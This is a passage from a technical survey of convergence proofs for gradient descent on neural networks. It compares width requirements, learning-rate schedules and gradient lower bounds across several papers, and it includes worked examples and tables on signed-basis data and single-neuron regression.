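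For the signed-basis data with δ = 0.01, the permitted R is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶, taking the unspecified constant as 1. Changing a margin by 1 within this distance takes 4 × 10¹⁰ neurons. If the outputs start at zero, reaching a logistic loss of 0.01 requires a margin change of 4.6, which takes about 9 × 10¹¹ neurons. Reaching a loss of 0.0001 takes four times as many. The width must grow at least as fast as the square of log(1/ε) for a target loss ε.

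Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021), in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-layer Networks?*, report that typical results of this kind need a width polynomial in 1/ε. They conclude that the approach cannot prove that a fixed network's logistic loss tends to zero. Wang and Ma avoid the problem because their sorted neurons can move any distance without switching on or off.

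### A learning rate that falls with accumulated loss

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *AdaLoss*, combine the wide-network proof with a learning rate that depends on the loss. At step k the learning rate is η/b_(k+1), where

b²_(k+1) = b²_k + α²√n ‖y − u(k)‖²,

and α is a tuning constant. The learning rate can only fall, and it falls fastest while the error is large. Wang and Ma's learning rate c/(tL) instead rises whenever the loss falls faster than 1/t.

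The difference comes from the two loss functions. For squared error in a wide network, the errors shrink geometrically, so their sum is finite and b_k converges to a finite value. For an exponential-type loss, a constant learning rate gives only a polynomial rate, and AdaLoss would barely change that rate. If the loss falls like 1/(t log t), the sum of the losses grows only like log log t, so the learning rate stays almost constant.

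Wu and colleagues also show that a constant learning rate in a wide network can be as large as order 1/‖H^∞‖, where ‖H^∞‖ is the largest eigenvalue of H^∞, compared with order λ₀/n² in the earlier proof. The number of steps is then of order (‖H^∞‖/λ₀) log(1/ε), up to logarithmic factors. On the signed-basis data, ‖H^∞‖ equals λ₀, so the number of steps does not depend on n, apart from those factors. The result requires an even larger width, of order n⁸/(λ₀⁴δ³).

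AdaLoss is designed to make training work without knowing ‖H^∞‖ in advance. If η/b₀ starts below the safe limit, the number of steps grows like log(1/ε). If it starts above the limit, the loss may rise at first. As long as the squared error exceeds ε, each step adds at least α²√n ε to b², so b reaches a safe value after on the order of 1/ε steps, which makes the guaranteed rate polynomial. The required width also contains a term in 1/ε, so the theorem does not prove that the loss of a fixed network tends to zero when the learning rate starts too large.

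This 1/ε may be an artifact of the analysis. For linear regression, Wu and colleagues removed it by observing that steps that are too large increase the error, which makes b grow quickly. The learning rate then becomes small enough after a number of steps that does not depend on ε.

### Gradient bounds that begin at a small loss

Lyu and Li need no assumption about the data or the width once the average loss is below ℓ(0)/n. Their gradient bound takes only a few lines for the exponential loss. Let z_i be the margin of example i. Since the inner product of θ with ∇f(x_i) is 2f(x_i),

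−θ · ∇L = (2/n) Σ_i e^(−z_i) z_i.

No single term e^(−z_i) can exceed nL, so every margin is at least log(1/(nL)), and therefore

‖∇L‖ ≥ 2L log(1/(nL)) / ‖θ‖.

The right-hand side is positive exactly when L is below 1/n, which is the threshold for this loss.

In general the threshold cannot be higher. If one example has no active neuron and gradient descent fits all the others, the logistic loss tends to ℓ(0)/n = (log 2)/n from above. This can happen on orthonormal data when the network is too narrow.

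The bound is useful only if ‖θ‖ does not grow too fast. Lyu and Li control it with the smoothed normalised margin

γ̃ = log(1/(nL)) / ‖θ‖².

Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least (θ · ∇L)²/‖θ‖². Inserting the bound on −θ · ∇L shows that log(1/(nL)) grows by at least as large a percentage as ‖θ‖² at every moment, so γ̃ never decreases. If γ̃₀ is its value when training crosses the threshold, ‖θ‖² is at most log(1/(nL))/γ̃₀, and

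‖∇L‖² ≥ 4γ̃₀ L² log(1/(nL)).

This gives the order 1/(t log t) used in the last phase of Theorem 5.2. Lyu and Li prove that this order is exact and that ‖θ‖ grows like √(log t). For networks whose output scales as the Dth power of the weights, the loss is of order 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/D)). A linear classifier has D = 1, which gives 1/t, and the two-layer networks here have D = 2, which gives 1/(t log t).

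The table compares the gradient bounds for a very wide network trained on the signed-basis data with n = 32, using the exponential loss and small steps after the first step.

| Training loss | Actual ‖∇L‖²/L² | Bound from the weight norm | Corrected V of Wang and Ma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.0001 | 0.0078 |
| 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.07 | 0.0078 |
| 0.0001 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.0078 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.60 | 3.04 | 0.0078 |

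Just below the threshold of 1/32, the bound from the weight norm is almost useless because it underestimates each margin by log n, or 3.5. This error matters less as the margins grow. Wang and Ma's V is a better bound just below the threshold but a weaker one once the loss falls to 0.01, which fits their decision to change methods at a loss of order 1/n.

### Discrete steps and a way to reach the threshold

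The gradient descent theorem of Lyu and Li requires a smooth output, which excludes the plain ReLU. Chatterji and colleagues smooth the ReLU's kink, using an activation function that is zero for negative z, z²/(2h) between 0 and h, and z − h/2 beyond h. The network has 2p neurons, h is 1/p, and half of the output weights are fixed at 1 and half at −1. The proof treats the trained biases as part of the input weights, written V_in here.

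Their gradient bound is

‖∇L‖ ≥ (5/6) L log(1/L) / ‖V_in‖.

The factor 2 in Lyu and Li's bound disappears because only one layer changes. Rounding the kink adds an error of at most h/2 per neuron, and at most 1 in total, to the margin in the calculation. The proof allows for this error and the missing log n by reducing the constant from 1 to 5/6, which requires a starting loss of at most 1/n^(1+C) for a large constant C.

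The constant C must be about 20 for the calculation behind the bound to cover every n. For n = 32, that means a starting loss near 10⁻³¹, but repeating the calculation for n = 32 alone gives a starting loss of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A weaker factor than 5/6 would allow a higher loss, so the large constant is mostly for convenience.

Chatterji and colleagues prove that the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t when the learning rate is Q log²(1/L), for a sufficiently small constant Q. They show by induction that ‖V_in‖ grows no faster than log²(1/L). The squared gradient is then at least of order L²/log²(1/L), and the learning rate cancels the logarithms, so each step lowers the loss by at least a multiple of L². Their curvature bound of 5pL would permit a learning rate of order 1/(pL), which is far larger late in training, so here too the polynomial rate depends on the chosen schedule.

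A companion theorem gives conditions under which training reaches the required loss from random weights. It assumes that the inputs have length 1 and form four tight clusters of similar size, two in each class, and that the centres of clusters with different labels have an inner product below a small positive constant. If p is at least a power of log(nd/δ), then for any β between 0 and 1/2, one step of size p^(−1/2−β) brings the loss below exp(−C₄ p^(1/2−β)) for some constant C₄.

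The exponent comes from adding up many small changes. Each neuron moves by about p^(−1/2−β), and there are 2p of them with output weights of size 1, so the margins grow to order p^(1/2−β). If we rescale the network so that the output weights are ±1/√(2p), the same step has a learning rate of 2p^(1/2−β), which grows with the width. This step resembles the single long step that fits Wang and Ma's data, but each neuron moves by less than its initial size, so most of the activation pattern stays the same.

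These conditions allow data that no linear classifier can separate. For example, the positive clusters can lie around e_1 and −e_1 and the negative clusters around e_2 and −e_2. Wang and Ma's assumption excludes this arrangement because e_1 and −e_1 have the same label and a negative inner product. However, the signed-basis data have 2d separate clusters, so they fit the four-cluster condition only in two dimensions.

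Another way to reach the threshold is to use a very wide network. The threshold depends only on n, so the training loss of a network with width polynomial in n can fall below it while the activation pattern has barely changed. Under gradient flow, Lyu and Li's argument can then cover the rest of training, with no further limit on how far the weights move. Their theorem does not cover this second stage for gradient descent on a plain ReLU network.

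### The balance that discrete steps break

On orthogonally separable data, Phuong and Lampert analyse training from near-zero weights with |a_k| = ‖b_k‖ for every neuron. Let v_k be the average of q_i y_i x_i over the n examples, counting inactive ones as zero. Gradient flow changes a_k at the rate b_k · v_k and b_k at the rate a_k v_k, so a_k² and ‖b_k‖² both change at the rate 2a_k (b_k · v_k) and their difference stays at zero. Because |a_k| and ‖b_k‖ remain equal, |a_k| can shrink by at most a bounded factor per unit of time, so the output weight a_k cannot change sign.

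A step of size η adds second-order terms. The difference a_k² − ‖b_k‖² changes by

η² [ (b_k · v_k)² − a_k² ‖v_k‖² ].

For example, if a = 1, b = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and η = 0.1, the step leaves a at 1 and moves b to (1, 0.1), so the difference falls from 0 to −0.01. For a balanced neuron, the bracket is never positive, so the input weights end up at least as large as the output weight.

How much this matters depends on the learning rate. For the exponential and logistic losses, ‖v_k‖ is at most L, so under Wang and Ma's schedule c/(tL) the change at step t is at most (c/t)² times the larger of a_k² and ‖b_k‖². The sum of 1/t² is less than 1.7, so the relative changes add up to less than 1.7c². With the learning rate c/L, the bound on the relative change is c² at every step, so the total need not stay small. Wang and Ma do not need balance, because the sorting keeps the signs of the output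 weights fixed.

Once each neuron is active on only one class, Phuong and Lampert apply Lyu and Li's result to the two linear networks, each of which then has a loss of order 1/(t log t). However, their stated probability of 1 − 2^(−m) only ensures that at least one class has a neuron to fit it, and the total loss stays above zero if the other class has none. Their own lemma shows that a neuron of the right sign that starts out active on a chosen example stays active on it. Each neuron has a 1/4 chance of this for a given class, so both classes have a neuron with probability at least 1 − 2(3/4)^m. For 20 neurons, this means a failure probability of at most 0.6%, rather than one in a million.

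A corollary in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) states that, on orthogonally separable data with exponential or logistic loss, gradient flow brings the loss to zero while the weight norm tends to infinity. In the limiting direction, |a_k| = ‖b_k‖ for every neuron.

More recent work on such data concerns which solution training reaches. For general networks, Lyu and Li prove only that the weights' direction approaches points satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximal margin. Lyu and colleagues show that on orthogonally separable data, all such points with neurons of both signs represent the same function, which has the largest possible normalised margin. In their paper on neural collapse, Min and colleagues prove that the hidden-layer outputs of all examples in a class end up pointing in the same direction. This follows once every neuron fitting a class points along a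 common vector u, because the hidden layer then maps x_i to u · x_i times a fixed vector.

### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, prove an exponential rate for squared error with a width of only 4 log(n/δ). Both layers train under gradient flow, and the labels can be any nonzero numbers. Each neuron must start with |a_k| ≥ ‖b_k‖, at any overall scale. Wang and Ma's initial weights satisfy this condition, but Dana et al. note that PyTorch's default settings almost never do.

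For inputs of length 1 and labels ±1, their data condition is

‖G_x − I‖ < 1/√n,

where G_x is the matrix of inner products between the inputs, I is the identity matrix, and the norm is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If all pairs of 100 inputs had the same positive inner product, it would have to be below about 0.001. For random inputs the norm is roughly 2√(n/d), so the dimension has to be about 4n², or 4 million for 1,000 examples.

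The condition ensures every example always has an active neuron of the right sign. For a positive example x_i, the relevant neuron is the one with the largest b_k · x_i among those with positive output weights. If the output on x_i is positive, this neuron must be active, since only neurons with positive output weights can make the output positive. If the output is zero or negative, the error on x_i is at least as large as its label, so x_i raises b_k · x_i at a rate of at least 1, up to a common factor. The other examples together can lower it at a rate of at most ‖G_x − I‖ times the length of the error vector, which is about √n at the start. The data condition keeps this product below 1, so b_k · x_i rises before it can reach zero.

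If the conserved difference a_k² − ‖b_k‖² starts positive, it keeps the output weights away from zero. Together with the active neurons, this bounds the squared gradient below by a multiple of the loss along the training path. Dana and colleagues call this multiple the local PL (Polyak–Łojasiewicz) curvature. It equals the current exponential decay rate of the loss, and for inputs of length 1 and labels ±1, its long-run average is at least 1/n in their units of time.

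On orthogonal data the rate can increase during training from order 1/n to order 1/√n. An example is one balanced neuron that has to fit n orthonormal examples with label +1. At the solution a(b · x_i) = 1 for every i, so ‖b‖² = n/a². Balance gives a² = ‖b‖², hence a² = √n. The curvature is of order a²/n, which is 1/√n at the solution but 1/n at the start, where a² does not depend on n. The paper conjectures that the final rate is of order 1/√n for typical random weights. In simulations with 1,000 to 2,000 orthogonal examples in 2,000 dimensions, three measures of the rate supported this.

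The signed-basis data do not satisfy the stated condition, because each e_j has inner product −1 with its negative and ‖G_x − I‖ is 1. In an appendix, Dana and colleagues extend the method to this case, an orthogonal basis together with its negatives. No neuron is active on both of two opposite inputs, so these inputs interact less than their inner product would imply. For n = 32 and δ = 0.01, their width condition requires 33 neurons, compared with 10¹⁶ for the frozen-pattern proof.

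Their data condition permits inner products of either sign, and therefore arbitrary labels, but requires weak interactions. Wang and Ma instead allow strong interactions and any number of examples in a fixed dimension, provided that every inner product has the right sign. With squared error, strongly correlated inputs can be harmful because, as Dana and colleagues explain, neurons starting from small weights may all turn towards one direction early in training and then be unable to fit every label.

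In practice, gradient descent seems to work with far more data than the theorem covers. Dana and colleagues trained 500 networks on 100-dimensional data, with widths proportional to log n for n examples. Nearly all reached zero loss with up to 2,900 examples, and almost none did with 3,100 or more. This limit grew in proportion to the dimension d, whereas the theorem covers a number of examples of order √d. Dana and colleagues name a proof for order d as the main open problem.

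The table lists the results. Widths and rates leave out constants, T is the sum of the learning rates, and δ is the failure probability.

| Result | Loss | Data | Width | Starting point | Algorithm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ma, Theorem 5.2 | exponential-type | inner products of the right sign, and part (ii) | log(n/δ) | random, very small input weights | gradient descent, both layers, rate set by loss | t^(−r) for any chosen r ≥ 1 |
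| Du and colleagues | squared | no two inputs parallel | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | random, standard normal input weights | gradient descent, input weights, constant rate | exponential |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | squared | distinct inputs | polynomial in n, depth and inverse distance | random | gradient descent, full or stochastic, hidden layers | exponential |
| Wu and colleagues | squared | λ₀ positive | n⁸/(λ₀⁴δ³), plus a term in 1/ε if the first rate is too large | random, standard normal input weights | gradient descent with AdaLoss, input weights | exponential, or 1/ε steps if the first rate is too large |
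| Lyu and Li | exponential-type | any | any | loss below ℓ(0)/n | gradient flow, or gradient descent on smooth networks | 1/(T log T) |
| Chatterji and colleagues, general | logistic | any | any | loss below 1/n^(1+C) | gradient descent, input weights, rate log²(1/L) | 1/t |
| Chatterji and colleagues, clusters | logistic | four tight clusters | power of log(nd/δ) | random | one fixed step, then as above | 1/t |
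| Phuong and Lampert | logistic | orthogonally separable | log(1/δ) for both classes | near zero, layers balanced | gradient flow, both layers | 1/(t log t) |
| Dana and colleagues | squared | nearly orthogonal inputs | log(n/δ) | random, output weights at least as large as input weights | gradient flow, both layers | exponential, with exponent at least of order 1/n |

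## Learning rates set by loss and weight size in general networks

The proofs compared so far rely on structured data, a very wide network or a loss that is already small. Mu and Klabjan's theorem allows any width, depth, training data and starting point, but guarantees only that the gradient is small at some step. For the data of Theorem 5.2, the gradient lower bound turns this into a guarantee about the loss.

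### A bound on the change in the gradient

A network with D layers of weights computes

f(x) = σ_D(W_D σ_(D−1)(… σ_1(W_1 x))),

where W_1, …, W_D are matrices of weights and each σ is an activation function. The two-layer network is the case D = 2, with no activation function after the last layer. Mu and Klabjan assume that each activation function has a bounded slope and that this slope changes at a bounded rate. Linear, tanh, sigmoid and softplus functions qualify, as do two smooth relatives of the ReLU called GELU and SiLU. The ReLU itself does not, because its slope jumps at zero. The loss must be non-negative, with a slope that also changes at a bounded rate. Squared error and the logistic loss meet this condition, but the exponential loss does not, since its curvature is unbounded on badly misclassified examples.

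Under these assumptions, any two weight vectors θ and θ′ satisfy

‖∇L(θ′) − ∇L(θ)‖ ≤ C ‖θ′ − θ‖ (1 + √L(θ)) P(‖θ‖, ‖θ′‖).

C is a constant, and P is the sum of all products ‖θ‖^j ‖θ′‖^k with j + k at most 2D − 2. Mu and Klabjan call this property double polynomial smoothness, because the polynomial involves the weight norms at both points. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to one layer's weights contains a product of the other D − 1 layers, so it can grow like ‖θ‖^(D−1). The curvature of the loss contains the square of this derivative, which gives the degree 2D − 2. For two layers the degree is 2, as in Wang and Ma's curvature bound of (‖θ‖² + 1)L.

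The general bound contains √L because the slope of squared error is proportional to the square root of the loss. The slope of the logistic loss is at most the loss itself, so the general bound is loose late in training. As the logistic loss falls from log 2 to zero, the factor 1 + √L only falls from 1.83 to 1, whereas Wang and Ma's bound can fall to zero if the weights grow slowly enough.

A bound that contains the norm at θ′ is awkward for choosing a step, because θ′ is the point that the step has yet to reach. Mu and Klabjan replace ‖θ′‖ with ‖θ‖ plus the length of the step, then integrate the bound along the step. The result depends only on the current weights and the step length, and it leads to the learning rate

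η_t = 1 / (ρ (1 + √L(θ(t))) (1 + ‖θ(t)‖ + … + ‖θ(t)‖^(2D−2))).

With this choice, each step lowers the loss by at least η_t‖∇L‖²/(2D).

The constant ρ makes these steps very short. For two layers with softplus activation and the logistic loss, ρ is 4,096 times the larger of the width and the input dimension, if no input coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value. With 100 neurons on the signed-basis data, a weight norm of 1 and a loss of log 2, the learning rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Wang and Ma's first step can be about 800,000 times as large. Part of this gap is avoidable, because the same estimates hold without the width factor if inputs have length at most 1 and the activation function is zero at zero, as tanh is.

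### The rate for two layers

For D = 2, each step lowers the loss by at least η_t‖∇L‖²/4. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the total over T steps satisfies

Σ η_t ‖∇L(θ(t))‖² ≤ 4L(θ(0)).

This sum also limits the growth of the weights. A step changes the squared norm by at most

2η_t ‖θ(t)‖ ‖∇L‖ + η_t² ‖∇L‖².

The learning rate is below 1/‖θ(t)‖², so √η_t ‖θ(t)‖ is below 1 and the first term is at most 2√η_t ‖∇L‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √η_t ‖∇L‖ over T steps is at most √T times the square root of the sum above. Therefore

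‖θ(T)‖² ≤ ‖θ(0)‖² + 4√(T L(θ(0))) + 4L(θ(0)),

and the squared norm grows no faster than √T.

The learning rate at step t is then at least of order 1/√t, so the learning rates over T steps add up to at least order √T. The sum of the squared gradients, weighted by the learning rates, is at most 4L(θ(0)). Dividing this bound by the sum of the learning rates shows that the smallest squared gradient is at most of order T^(−1/2).

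### The effect of depth

A similar argument gives the rate at any depth. Let S be the sum of the learning rates so far. The weights have moved a distance of at most order √S, again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The next learning rate is at least of order 1/‖θ‖^(2D−2), and hence at least of order 1/S^(D−1). S grows by at least this much at each step, so it reaches at least order T^(1/D) after T steps, and the smallest squared gradient is therefore at most of order T^(−1/D). Mu and Klabjan obtain the same exponent by induction on the weight norm.

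| Layers | Bound on the weight norm | Bound on the smallest squared gradient | Increase in steps to cut the last bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(1/4) | T^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 4 | T^(1/8) | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| 8 | T^(1/16) | T^(−1/8) | 100 million times |

The weights may grow more slowly in a deep network, but the learning rate depends on a higher power of their norm. If the weights stay bounded, the convergence rate is 1/T at every depth, and a small constant learning rate achieves it.

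Mu and Klabjan give no matching lower bound. They leave open whether gradient descent slows down with depth in this way and whether the constants must depend on the width and grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10

They tested the schedule on CIFAR-10, using GELU networks with 512 neurons in each hidden layer. They trained with batches of 512 images and the multi-class cross-entropy loss. The theorem doesn't cover either choice, because it assumes the full gradient and a single output. They also replaced 1/ρ in the learning rate with 0.75 ‖θ(0)‖^(2D−2), so the runs test how the learning rate changes over time, but not the tiny steps that the theorem requires.

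In these runs, the adaptive schedule lowered the loss faster and more steadily than constant learning rates of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1. It began with large steps and shortened them as the weights grew. If the initial weight norm is well above 1 and the loss starts near log 10, the first learning rate is about 0.3, three times the largest constant rate. A schedule that starts high and decays without measuring the weights might do as well, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from measuring them.

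A second experiment isolated the effect of depth. Adding layers normally adds parameters, so Mu and Klabjan kept the number of parameters fixed by making every later layer reuse part of the first layer's weight matrix. The theorem still applies because the norm of part of a matrix cannot exceed the norm of the whole matrix. Deeper networks converged more slowly with both constant and adaptive learning rates. The eight-layer network was the slowest, although its adaptive learning rate was higher than the others for much of training.

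Mu and Klabjan take this as a sign that the dependence on depth is fundamental, at least for this broad class of networks. However, the slowdown in the theorem comes from growing weights forcing shorter steps, and this cannot explain why deeper networks were also slower at a constant learning rate. In their runs, deeper networks also had a longer plateau at the start, where the loss surface is flatter, and this could account for much of the difference.

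The two-layer network was an exception, as its loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off above the losses of all the deeper networks. When they extended training from 100 to 1,000 passes through the data, the weight norm kept growing while the loss barely changed. They suggest that the weights were heading towards a stationary point at infinity.

### A small gradient with a large loss

A theorem that holds for every dataset cannot guarantee that the loss tends to zero. If the same input appears once with label +1 and once with label −1, the average logistic loss on the two examples is at least log 2 for every network. The gradient can still tend to zero, and Mu and Klabjan's theorem applies to this case too.

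A theorem that allows any starting point cannot guarantee global convergence, even for data that a network can fit. With tanh, GELU or ReLU activation, gradient descent that starts at the saddle at zero stays there, and the bound on the smallest squared gradient holds trivially because the gradient is zero.

### Adding the gradient lower bound

For the data in Theorem 5.2, the inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ V L² rules out both cases. If the smallest squared gradient norm over T steps is of order T^(−1/2), the loss at that step is at most of order T^(−1/4). The loss never rises under this schedule, so the same bound holds at step T.

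This calculation uses the lower bound at only one step. If we use it at every step, the descent inequality becomes

L(θ(t+1)) ≤ L(θ(t)) − (V η_t/4) L(θ(t))².

Dividing by L(θ(t)) L(θ(t+1)) shows that 1/L rises by at least V η_t/4 at each step. The learning rates add up to order √T, so the loss is at most of order T^(−1/2).

The lower bound also limits how far the weights can move. The length of a step is η_t‖∇L‖, and the loss falls by at least η_t‖∇L‖²/4. Since ‖∇L‖ is at least √V L, the length is at most

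(4/√V) (L(θ(t)) − L(θ(t+1))) / L(θ(t)) ≤ (4/√V) log(L(θ(t)) / L(θ(t+1))).

When we sum the steps, the intermediate losses cancel, and the total distance is at most (4/√V) times the logarithm of the overall reduction in loss. While the loss is above 1/T, the weight norm is therefore at most of order log T, not T^(1/4). The learning rates then stay above order 1/(log T)², which gives the last row of the table.

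| Where the proof uses ‖∇L‖² ≥ V L² | Guaranteed order of the loss |
|---|---|
| At the step with the smallest gradient | T^(−1/4) |
| In the decrease at every step | T^(−1/2) |
| In every decrease and in the bound on the weights | (log T)²/T |

V affects the constants in these bounds but not the exponents, whereas the exponent Vc/2 in Theorem 5.2 is proportional to V.

This also applies to the ReLU, even though Mu and Klabjan's theorem excludes it. No learning rate can undo the sorting, so from step 1 onwards we can replace the ReLU network with the two linear networks that fit the two classes. Linear activation meets the smoothness assumption. Each example depends on only some of the weights, which is harmless because leaving out weights cannot increase the norm.

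The gradient lower bound also holds under the new schedule, since it needs only the sorting and output weights that do not shrink. The logistic loss meets Mu and Klabjan's assumption directly. For the exponential loss, all margins are positive after the first step, so we can replace the part of the loss below margin zero with a quadratic that has bounded curvature, without changing the training path. The rates in the table therefore seem to hold for a ReLU network on the data of Theorem 5.2, if the first step follows that theorem and later steps follow Mu and Klabjan's schedule. We infer this from the two proofs, and neither paper states it.

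The same limit on the distance also improves the guarantee for the learning rate c/(‖θ‖²L), which was a loss of order t^(−V/4). With the logistic loss and a small enough c, each step lowers the loss by at least η_t‖∇L‖²/2, so the distance is at most (2/√V) times the logarithm of the reduction in loss. Let

s = ‖θ(1)‖ + (2/√V) log(L(θ(1)) / L(θ(t))),

which is an upper bound on ‖θ(t)‖. A step lowers log L by at least Vc/(2‖θ‖²), and hence by at least Vc/(2s²). This raises s by at least c√V/s² and s³ by at least 3c√V. So s grows at least as fast as t^(1/3), and the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−k t^(1/3)) for some positive k, which is faster than any power of t.

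For the signed-basis data with n = 32, V = 1/512 and c = 0.05, this guarantees that the loss reaches the threshold log 2/32 within about 6 × 10⁸ steps. The earlier argument for the same learning rate gave a bound with about 2,760 digits. The new bound is still far above the actual number of steps, but it covers every data set that satisfies the assumption of Theorem 5.2. On all of them, training both layers with a learning rate based on the weight norm converges faster than polynomially.

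### Stationary points of wide networks

Another way to connect the gradient to the loss is to show that stationary points with positive loss are exceptional. Yuqing Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, does this for squared error and a wide family of networks that includes transformers. The activation functions must be analytic (equal to a power series near every point), which excludes the ReLU. The main example requires one layer near the output to have more than nd hidden neurons, for n training examples with inputs and outputs of dimension d. For 32 training examples in 16 dimensions, that layer needs at least 513 neurons. The other layers can be narrow, but Mu and Klabjan still consider the condition unrealistic.

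The argument uses the matrix J whose rows are the gradients of every output on every example. If r is the vector of all the errors, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr/n. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, which is the Gram matrix for a network with several outputs. Then

‖∇L‖² ≥ (2μ/n) L.

If the rows of J are linearly independent, then μ is positive and the gradient is zero only if every error is zero. A stationary point where the rows are independent therefore fits all the examples exactly and is a global minimum.

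Yuqing Wang shows that dependent rows are rare by using the determinants of square blocks of J. These are analytic functions of the weights and inputs, and the width condition ensures that at least one of them is not zero everywhere. That determinant vanishes only on a set of measure zero, so the rows can be dependent only there. The starting points from which gradient descent would reach dependent rows at a later step also have measure zero, after excluding finitely many learning rates and allowing a tiny rescaling of the layers. A random start therefore keeps μ positive at every step with probability 1.

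The result holds for almost all inputs drawn from a continuous distribution, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a particular data set such as the signed-basis data. It avoids the problem of identical inputs with different labels because such a distribution produces identical inputs with probability zero.

A positive μ at every step still does not ensure that the loss tends to zero, because μ can shrink during training. For example, suppose the guaranteed fraction of the loss removed at step s is 1/(s + 1)². Every fraction is positive, but the product of the remaining fractions,

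(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…,

converges to 1/2, so the guarantee never goes below half of the initial loss. Yuqing Wang accordingly separates the statement about stationary points from the statement about training. Gradient descent may avoid the exceptional set at every step and still approach a stationary point inside it, where the loss can be positive.

The convergence theorem guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most a chosen ε. It uses a constant learning rate and assumes a condition that limits how strongly gradient steps can push the weights away from a stationary point, which keeps them within some distance R of that point until training reaches the region. Yuqing Wang shows that every continuously differentiable loss satisfies a version of this condition when ε is positive, but the general bound lets R grow like 1/ε. The permitted learning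 rate then shrinks as a power of ε, so one fixed rate does not cover every ε.

Mu and Klabjan's schedule avoids this limit on the weights, which can grow without bound while the learning rate adjusts to them. But neither theorem provides a lower bound like Wang and Ma's, in which V stays fixed throughout training. Yuqing Wang notes that without a positive lower limit on μ, the loss may still converge to zero, but only at a polynomial rate.

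## A problem where extra neurons force a polynomial rate

On the data of Theorem 5.2, the polynomial rate comes from the learning rate schedule and the proof. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, study a regression problem where extra neurons cause the polynomial rate. A network with one neuron converges exponentially. With two or more neurons, the loss after T steps is at most of order 1/T³, and Xu and Du prove that gradient flow from a typical start converges no faster.

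### Several neurons learning one

The network has m neurons whose output weights stay at 1, so its output is f(x) = Σ_k max(0, b_k · x). It has to imitate a single target neuron, max(0, v · x). The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and the loss is an average over that whole distribution:

L = ½ E[(f(x) − max(0, v · x))²].

The loss is zero exactly when every b_k is a non-negative multiple of v and the b_k add up to v. Each coordinate of b_k starts as a Gaussian draw with variance σ², and gradient descent uses a constant learning rate η.

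Xu and Du's convergence theorem requires small σ and η, and d at least of order log(m/δ) for a failure probability δ. After a warm-up of order (log m)/(mη) steps, the loss after T further steps is at most of order m⁴‖v‖²/(ηT)³. Their lower bound covers gradient flow with m ≥ 2. At every time t after the warm-up,

L ≥ 1/(Kt + γ)³,

where K and γ do not depend on t. Xu and Du call this an exact characterisation of the rate. However, the lower bound assumes infinitely small steps, so it leaves open whether long steps could be faster.

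The conditions on σ and η are extreme. Each neuron's initial length, about σ√d, must be at most of order m^(−4226)‖v‖. For two neurons, this is about 10⁻¹²⁷² times the length of the target, and the learning rate must then be at most about 10⁻²⁵⁹⁵, up to constant factors. Xu and Du's simulations used much larger values, σ = 0.1 and η = 0.05 with ‖v‖ = 1, and the measured exponent still moved towards −3 for every width above one.

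### Alignment, growth and slow convergence

The proof divides training into three phases. At first the neurons are so short that the network's output is negligible. A step then moves b_k in approximately the direction

‖v‖ sin θ_k b̄_k + (π − θ_k) v,

where θ_k is the angle between b_k and v, and b̄_k is b_k scaled to length 1. Both coefficients are positive, so each step pulls the neuron towards v. The angles start between 60 and 120 degrees with high probability, and all become small while the neurons are still short.

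The neurons then grow. Let r = Σ_k b_k − v be the error in their sum. When all the angles are small, the gradient for every neuron is close to r/2, so one step multiplies r by about 1 − mη/2. The combined length therefore approaches the length of v at an exponential rate. Showing that the angles stay small during this growth is harder, because each neuron's angle depends on the others. Xu and Du show this by bounding the sum of sin²(θ_k/2) over all the neurons.

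By the third phase, the neurons nearly add up to v, and most of the remaining error comes from small differences between their directions, which shrink slowly.

### Two neurons with the right sum

To see why, consider two neurons, b_1 = (½, q) and b_2 = (½, −q), where the first coordinate is along a unit vector v and the second is perpendicular to it. Their sum is v. If both neurons are active on an input x, their outputs correctly add up to v · x, and if both are inactive, the output is correctly zero. The network is wrong only when exactly one neuron is active, which happens when |x_1| < 2q|x_2|. These inputs form two thin wedges along the boundary where v · x = 0.

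The error inside the wedges is q|x_2| − |x_1|/2, which is of order q, and the wedges contain a fraction of about 4q/π of all inputs. The average squared error is therefore of order q² times q. Working out the integral for small q gives

L ≈ 4q³/(3π).

For q = 0.01, the network is wrong on 1.3% of inputs and the loss is 4.2 × 10⁻⁷.

At an ordinary minimum, the loss grows like the square of the distance, and each gradient step removes a fixed fraction of that distance. Here the loss is cubic in q, so its slope is quadratic, and a step lowers q by only about 2ηq²/π. The fraction removed is proportional to q and shrinks with it. Equivalently, 1/q rises by about 2η/π per step, which gives

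q ≈ π/(2ηT) and L ≈ π²/(6(ηT)³).

Xu and Du analyse the same symmetric pair with rougher constants and find the same exponent. The next table compares this pair, starting at q = 0.1, with a single neuron that points along v but is slightly too short. Both runs start at a loss of 0.00042 and use η = 0.05.

| Target loss | Steps with one neuron | Steps with two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 120 | 2,050 |
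| 10⁻⁹ | 256 | 23,300 |
| 10⁻¹² | 393 | 236,000 |

The flat direction exists because one neuron can move sideways while the other moves the opposite way, leaving the sum unchanged. With a single neuron, nothing cancels a sideways move, so the loss rises quadratically in every direction.

### A gradient bound with exponent 2/3

For general m, Xu and Du prove that in the third phase

‖∇L‖ ≥ c L^(2/3),

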